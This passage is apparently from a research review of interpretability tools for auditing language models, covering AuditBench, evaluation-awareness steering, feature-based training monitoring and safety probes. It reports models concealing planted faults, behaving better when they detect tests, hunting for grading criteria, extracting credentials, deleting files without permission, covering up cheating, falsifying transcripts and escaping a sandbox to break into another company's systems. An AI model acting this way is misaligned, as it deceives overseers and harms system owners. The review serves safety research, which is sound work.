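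The researchers made the task easier than a real audit by training the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned the habits but not reward models, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to read. The success rates also can't be compared directly with the 13 per cent from 2025, because the auditor was different and the new scoring rules gave more credit for evidence from activations.

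Reading many layers at once might solve the layer problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave activations from 28 layers to an NLA for the small model Qwen3-8B. This NLA detected concepts added at an early layer more often than an ordinary NLA, and did about as well or better on their other tests. They also made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true statements and penalising false ones at the end of training.

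More training did not always make an NLA more useful. Every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but two later fell while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written, and the other whether they included a plausible method for reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions can lose information an auditor needs if it adds little to the reconstruction.

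### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An auditing game with one model can't show whether a tool works on other faults. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, training half on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. Many of these models readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. The stronger method also used disclosures as examples of what not to write.

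The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing. The table shows its success rates for some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Success (%) |
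|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Model continues raw text, with helper | 58.0 |
| Model writes the user's messages, with helper | 53.2 |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned not to reveal the planted problem. For example, when asked to write a user's message, one model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to discover that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

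Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

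SAEs did help a lot with one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance. But two of the tools with a helper succeeded in 15 attempts each, and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14.

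The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The agent received features from a fixed set of 50 general prompts and could not request features for its own prompts, but it could direct the helper towards any subject it suspected. A feature for a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations might never have been active on those 50 prompts. AuditBench therefore provides little evidence about how useful SAEs would be to an auditor who could apply them to suspicious conversations.

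In a discussion of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was surprised that training models not to confess had weakened the tools that use a model's internals about as much as the others, since the training targeted only attacks through conversation. The commenter thought this gave meaningful reason to doubt that interpretability would help with audits. Another agreed that current methods had done poorly but thought much better ones might exist. The later audit by Shone and Dunlap gives this reply some support, since information about neurons raised the success rate.

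### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. The helper made up for this by producing many inputs from a single request, which explains much of the difference between the two versions of each tool in the table.

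Tools can also distract the auditing agent. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

An agent may miss a planted problem even when it has relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for cheating. Someone who already knows the planted behaviour can easily see how these features relate to it, but the agent had to choose among a huge number of possible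 faults. A tool's score when tested alone therefore probably overstates its value in an audit. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

These trials test only whether an auditor can name a model's faulty behaviour or its cause. Nobody has to fix the model, but any gain in safety depends on both finding faults and fixing them. If auditors found 15 per cent of faults and developers could repair 80 per cent of those, 12 per cent of all faults would be fixed.

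Fixing a problem may not require features, even when features led to its discovery. For instance, ordinary further training reversed most emergent misalignment. The misalignment can return under some prompts, however, so fixes need to be tested separately.

A developer who knows the cause of a fault might repair it more thoroughly. One who noticed only the chocolate could train the model to stop adding it and leave the other 46 habits in place. A developer who knew the motive behind all the habits could look for the documents that taught it. NLAs helped auditors find this kind of cause, but the audits did not test whether knowing the cause leads to better repairs.

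Planted problems would suit such a test because AuditBench already has an automatic measure of how strongly a model shows its planted behaviour across 50 scenarios. Researchers could give one group of developers a report from an auditor with access to features, and another group a report from an auditor without it. They could then measure how much of the behaviour remained after each group's repair and what abilities the model had lost.

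### Are planted faults easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a small, narrow set of examples, which can leave an unusually clear trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 such models with those of the originals. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even on apparently unrelated text, and an AI agent that could see them identified the purpose of the training far more often than agents that could only question the models. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because normal training mixes many subjects and goals.

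In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often, then tried to detect it with four interpretability methods, including activation oracles and steering.

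Detection varied widely between training methods, and no simple ranking held across behaviours and models. The most realistic method, which mixed the examples into the model's original training, often made the behaviour harder to detect, and training a second model to imitate the first usually made it harder still. SAEs gave so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. All their models had about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

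Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones when the model has learned to conceal them, as the models in AuditBench and the 2025 game had. A fault that arises by accident may show up in ordinary conversation.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising answers from ordinary models, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B misread a function that produces random numbers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

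Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Opus could consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, but none helped. On Gemma, the tools changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across settings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Planted faults may be easier to find because they show up as something out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

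This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed. An auditing agent has to discover an unknown fault, while Opus already knew the behaviour and a possible cause, and only had to judge whether they were connected. The tools might have failed because of this difference and not because the behaviour was natural. A fairer comparison would use the same task for planted and natural behaviours.

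Researchers can test explanations without planting faults, although the usual defence of planted faults is that only they have a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues scored explanations of natural behaviour by editing the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing also tested NLAs without planting anything, using essays whose writers' native languages were on record. They found that Qwen3-8B usually named the language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself.

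But both approaches need a fact that someone can check without looking inside the model. No such check exists for whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. For questions like this, researchers still have to plant the answer, but they can plant it in several ways and see whether a tool works on all of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic a planted fault is, and reports that they correlate with how easily auditors find the fault. It also warns that researchers could optimise for these measures without making the faults more realistic.

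## Case reports from frontier models before and after release

Developers have also used interpretability on models without deliberately planted faults that they were about to release or were already using themselves. Most of the evidence comes from *system cards*, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Unlike a laboratory experiment, a system card can show whether developers changed a model's training or release because of what they learned from its features.

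### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test for misaligned behaviour with *honeypots*, invented scenarios designed to elicit it. A honeypot is less informative if the model detects the test, since it may then behave better than in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model was the company's first to include tests from this branch of interpretability. The main test measured how much of the model's good behaviour depended on *evaluation awareness*, meaning a representation that it is being tested, whether or not the model states this.

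The researchers first compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training as an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on honeypots. In one set of honeypots, the largest increase was in a feature for fake or suspicious content. For this set, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. On ordinary chat questions, the largest increases were mainly in features for conversation formatting.

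They then chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, they subtracted the activation on "The following is a real scenario" from the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario". They steered against each direction at every token and ran the honeypots again. The table gives the results in per cent.

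| Test | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered (highest) | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 | about 11 |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | not given |

On the general honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Only some of the directions led to misaligned actions, mostly on 1 to 5 per cent of prompts. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features with the same strength as the chosen features. Mentions of testing fell by a smaller amount and the model took no misaligned actions, so the disturbance from steering probably doesn't explain the result on its own. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers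 did not scale them to the same length.

The highest rate, eight misaligned actions on 100 prompts, is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. It was also the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to get a large effect without garbled output, both of which tend to exaggerate the effect. However, the model may represent being tested in ways that none of the 14 directions captured. If so, completely removing its awareness of being tested would have a larger effect.

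The steering may also have done more than suppress the model's awareness of being tested. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that proved its own misconduct. When the researchers suppressed the direction for that awareness, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic noted that unsteered models usually reason about such an action before taking it, so the steering may have made the model reason less well. Anthropic also could not rule out that the directions partly represent ethical behaviour, though it thought this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels referred to good or bad conduct.

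The earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the same steering, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions rose above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained some of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved for other reasons.

In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the feature for fake content led the model to train on user data marked "do not use" in one case and, in another, to keep a mine running at full production while polluted water poisoned people downstream. These two examples were selected, but the strongest effects across 50 scenarios were clearly larger than those of random features.

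The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour in 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version. Among answers that did not mention a test, four of the features distinguished aligned from misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain little of why the model's behaviour varied between answers.

Anthropic stressed that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since recognising a test might remind the model of its principles. It called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of testing before release. But its account of the release decision relies on tests of dangerous capabilities and doesn't mention the steering results. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the experiment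 as an example that had shaped his thinking.

### The same test on later models

By April 2026, the test no longer used SAE features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering an early version of the model against three directions made from pairs of prompts. The directions represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For random controls, the researchers made directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These are better controls for directions made from prompt pairs than random SAE features would be.

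Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also used text descriptions of the model's activations, like those from a natural language autoencoder, to measure how often the activations suggested awareness of a test that the model did not mention. About 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in these conversations showed evaluation awareness, usually unstated. Unstated awareness appeared in about 29 per cent of conversations and in most full investigations, each of which can contain several conversations. It appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's everyday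 use of the model for coding.

In June, Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also studies *grader awareness*, in which a model's activations represent that its work will be scored. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in real use. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic wrote in its summary for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour, although the model's activations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

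Measured awareness rose again in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. This time an AI investigator used interpretability tools to examine each test conversation, and another model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 means that the evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the tested model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

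cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That is the question the suppression test was designed to answer. A reader can learn from the 43 per cent that awareness often seemed to matter, but not how much to discount the model's good test results.

A small outside experiment suggests that the discount could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task on which the models cheated and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative. Adding a sentence to a prompt requires no access to activations, so it is a natural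 baseline for the suppression test.

Outsiders can't run the suppression test on a closed model. They depend on the developer to choose the directions, the strength and the scenarios, and to publish the result. Anthropic changed its methods and measures from one system card to the next, so the percentages don't form a trend across the whole series. Still, it published results that made its models look less reliable.

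### Monitoring training with features

Training an assistant produces far more text than people can read. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to choose which *transcripts*, or records of the model's attempts at training tasks, to examine. Anthropic had not done this on such a scale before.

The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system wrote contrasting examples of each concept and used them to find matching features. The researchers later added features that had stood out in individual investigations. At intervals during training, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each. They flagged a transcript if this value exceeded 99 per cent of the values in a reference set.

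With this threshold, each feature flags about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong. If a developer monitored 50 features and they varied independently, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. The flagged transcripts therefore had to be filtered. Claude sorted them into groups and removed those in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

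Anthropic describes three of the episodes that this process found:

- A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria.
- Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model worked around the limits of its tools. Unable to finish a task in a web browser, it opened another application and ran commands there.
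- A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files. It was supposed to delete them, but a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool.

In the third episode, the model solved the task by emptying the files. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, as in emergent misalignment. The features may have been useful here because the solution looks harmless, and someone reading only the text could easily have thought it was sensible.

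This is the clearest case in which features affected how a developer trained a model. Anthropic sometimes corrected problems in training after the monitoring found them. It never used feature values as a reward, which avoids directly training the model to evade the monitor. But it doesn't say how many problems it corrected, how it corrected them or whether the model behaved better afterwards.

The account of the monitoring also lacks a comparison with a simpler method, such as having another language model read the same transcripts and flag suspicious ones without access to activations. A fair test would give one group of reviewers the transcripts flagged using features and another group the same number flagged by the language model, then count the real problems each group found. Without this comparison, the three episodes show that reviewers can find problems using features, but not how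 many of those problems the simpler method would have missed or how many problems went undetected.

### Explaining destructive actions

Anthropic also used features to investigate why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active while it searched the memory. This suggests the model represented the action as risky, though Anthropic found no clear evidence that it represented it as wrong.

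When the researchers steered against the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and stopped looking for credentials. Moderate steering towards the feature also made the model search less, because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and the disapproval attached to it. A developer who turned the feature down because of its label might therefore remove the disapproval as well.

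The researchers also took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and stopped each one just before that action. They then steered the model with features and other directions and let it continue. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character made them less likely. Steering towards caution or negative emotion also made the model deliberate more, which seemed to make the risks more prominent.

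The same directions also followed this pattern in unsteered sessions, which supports the explanation better than steering alone would. This doesn't make steering a safety measure, because a developer would still have to check whether a more frustrated or cautious model refused harmless work or did it less well. Anthropic writes that destructive behaviour became much rarer and less severe in the final model, but doesn't attribute this to the steering experiments.

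Anthropic found it hard to attribute changes during training to particular features, because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. A simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases or commands, was better at tracing some of the behaviour to its source. It found examples that had directly rewarded very similar actions.

In two rarer cases, an early version of the model covered up what it had done. In one, it accidentally saw the answer to a task after being told not to look, then submitted that answer with a deliberately wide margin of error. Features for cheating were inactive when it wrote the search that exposed the answer and became active once the answer appeared. This supports the view that the model found the answer by accident but hid this on purpose. However, the model had written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight",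 so an attentive reader could have found the cover-up without the features. The same is true of the other case, in which the model called its own plan "sneaky".

Activations sometimes revealed more than the text. One model used macros (small programs) despite being told not to, and added a line of code declaring that it had not used any. It never mentioned a grader, but text descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to misleading one. The SAE showed no feature for grader awareness, perhaps because it was too small to have learned one. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness caused the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such descriptions had already helped diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

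A developer found all these episodes by looking for striking behaviour. Nobody knows how often the same features were active during harmless work, except where Anthropic compared similar sessions. The cases are useful for forming hypotheses, but we can't estimate a success rate from them. Anthropic also didn't say that they influenced the release. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

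### Steering in a released product

Anthropic briefly announced a measure that could include steering a public model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 would initially become less effective when users asked for help building highly capable AI, without notifying them. The methods could include steering vectors, changes to the prompt or a form of fine-tuning.

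The hidden limit drew heavy criticism, and Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens. Critics objected to the secrecy, so the episode doesn't show that steering failed. It also doesn't show that steering makes a model safer in general, since the limit was only meant to make the model worse at one kind of work.

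### Probes in production

Developers train probes on a model's activations to recognise dangerous requests, then run the probes while the model is working. This is the most established use of activations in commercial systems, and it doesn't involve SAE features. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described systems in which a probe checks the traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a language model for a closer look, in papers reviewed in *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*. Suppose that 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that the probe flags 20,000 exchanges, including 950 of the harmful ones. If the language model recognises 90 per cent of those 950, the system catches 855 harmful exchanges, and the language model, which takes more compute, checks only 2 per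 cent of the traffic. But the 50 harmful exchanges the probe misses never reach the language model, so even a perfect language model would catch only 950.

Anthropic's probes use every layer and examine both the user's request and the model's answer, while DeepMind's use one middle layer and examine only the request. Anthropic focused on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and DeepMind on cyberattacks. Anthropic's system did well against people hired or invited to break it. DeepMind found that existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method it tested. This doesn't mean DeepMind's probes are worse, because cyberattacks are a harder subject.

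Both systems look for misuse by people, while OpenAI applies probes to the behaviour of its own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes check every token the model produces and escalate worrying signals, according to *Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough?*, a LessWrong post.

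The output of these probes determines what gets a closer look, so they are better evidence that a model's internals can be part of a working safety measure than most of the system-card cases are. They are weaker evidence that interpretable features improve safety, because a probe doesn't need such features. To show that these probes improve on simpler monitoring, a developer would have to report how many real incidents the probes caught that the later layers of monitoring would have missed on their own.

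### Investigating incidents

In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey gives two examples of models whose written reasoning has become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team's priorities also changed because of a growing need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Explaining these incidents often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the action.

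Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents that the company had disclosed that summer. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after an outside company misconfigured a test environment. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

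Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards but had not eliminated them. In June, its interpretability tools had also indicated that Mythos 5 represented reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company gave the incident disclosures as the reason, but still put Fable 5.1 on general release.

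Investigators studied OpenAI's most serious incident without looking inside the model. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and he found none in OpenAI's own report.

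Activations might have been useful because the transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. But OpenAI also concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, without reading activations. Henry accepts that interpretability tools are still poorly suited to long tasks with many steps.

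The investigators could not have tried those tools anyway. METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers no longer had access either. To make a later investigation possible, a developer needs to keep the same version of the model and an accurate copy of what it read and wrote. The developer doesn't need to store every activation, because running the same text through the same model reproduces them closely.

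## Why a passed test may not carry over to real use

Most of the experiments on features used a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and one version of one model. A commercial product may handle millions of requests, some from people trying to get around its safeguards, and its developer regularly replaces the model. A feature-based safeguard can pass a careful test, with random controls and a strong baseline, and still fail under those conditions.

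### What the dictionary leaves out

When researchers clamp a feature, the other features and the reconstruction error usually reach the later layers unchanged. If these also contribute to the behaviour, the clamp doesn't remove their contribution.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever its activation has a component above 5 along some direction. On the test prompts, the chosen feature contributes 6 and everything else contributes 2. Setting the feature to zero lowers the total from 8 to 2, which prevents the harmful answer. On a request with unusual wording, the feature contributes 1 and everything else contributes 6. Setting the feature to zero now lowers the total only from 7 to 6, so the model still gives the harmful answer. The feature adds to the total in both cases, but in the second the other contributions exceed 5 without it.

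The error is more than random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the error vector from the original activation with a simple linear formula. They also found that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same text as smaller ones, so making an SAE larger may not remove the error. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) reported in June that suppressed behaviour could return while the feature was still clamped.

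Developers can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error by training it on one subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on clinical text that had a smaller error on that text than general-purpose SAEs did. The remaining error was less linear, and so harder for any SAE to capture. This approach also requires developers to know the dangerous subject in advance, which gives up some of an SAE's main advantage, that it can find features nobody specified.

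An incomplete safeguard can still be useful. If clamping a feature halves the number of harmful answers that ordinary users receive, they benefit even if the model can still produce such answers in other ways. Those other ways matter much more if the developer promises that the model *cannot* do something, or if attackers have time to look for them. They also matter if training continues. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, for example, misalignment returned through other features.

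### Different features from the same data

An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of a single feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

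Many of the unshared features still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have found the first feature and could not have told from that SAE that it was missing.

This can happen because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose a model spreads related concepts evenly over a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300. Each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two SAEs share no features even though they cover the same plane.

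Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, under a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. The features that almost never reappeared still lay in much the same region of the activation space from one SAE to the next. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

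This is the best reply to the problem of instability, but it is less reassuring for safety. The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. A feature for a rare and dangerous subject contributes little to predictions on average, so it could be unstable and still matter a lot on the few requests about that subject. But most of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, which are unlikely to matter for safety.

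Good benchmark scores don't show that features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the 500-million-token SAE on reconstruction and several other tests, but only 2 per cent of its features matched that SAE's features under a strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Researchers may not need many training runs to do this, because *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to predict a feature's stability from six simple statistics.

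Some changes to training may make features more reproducible and easier to steer. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with a penalty on large weights. The share of live features that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, and steering succeeded in 13 per cent of trials, up from 6 per cent. But the penalty left about 90 per cent of the features dead, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of the same benefit. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), another proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable partly because its decoder started from the same directions in every run, while the ordinary SAEs it was compared with started from different ones.

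If steering with a feature passes the tests, it works in that model, even if another SAE would have found different features. This instability matters more when the developer updates the model and trains a new SAE, because the new dictionary may have no close match for the old feature. The developer would then have to choose another feature and repeat the tests.

### Random baselines that score well

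Researchers often cite good labels and benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country the model assigns to Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

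This baseline is only partly random. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). A direction that started at right angles to a concept could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well but still miss most of the rare features.

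Even a network that has learned nothing can produce features whose labels score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. But features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would.

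Some of the standard tests are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin checks whether scores change when a test is rerun with a different seed, and whether they match the true quality of SAEs on artificial data. Two common tests of interventions did so badly that he recommends dropping them. The most reliable test measured how well features detect concepts in 113 datasets.

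Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. The results do little to weaken the evidence from an experiment that measures a harm directly and has its own random control, such as BLOCK-EM, where penalising the chosen features prevented misalignment and penalising random ones didn't. But a good label score or benchmark score can't replace that kind of experiment.

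### No reliable examples of deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most, *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether an answer counts as strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and researchers may not be able to tell what those are from the answer's text.

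A model may give a false answer without representing what the user will believe. For example, if researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may learn only to connect that name with wrong answers.

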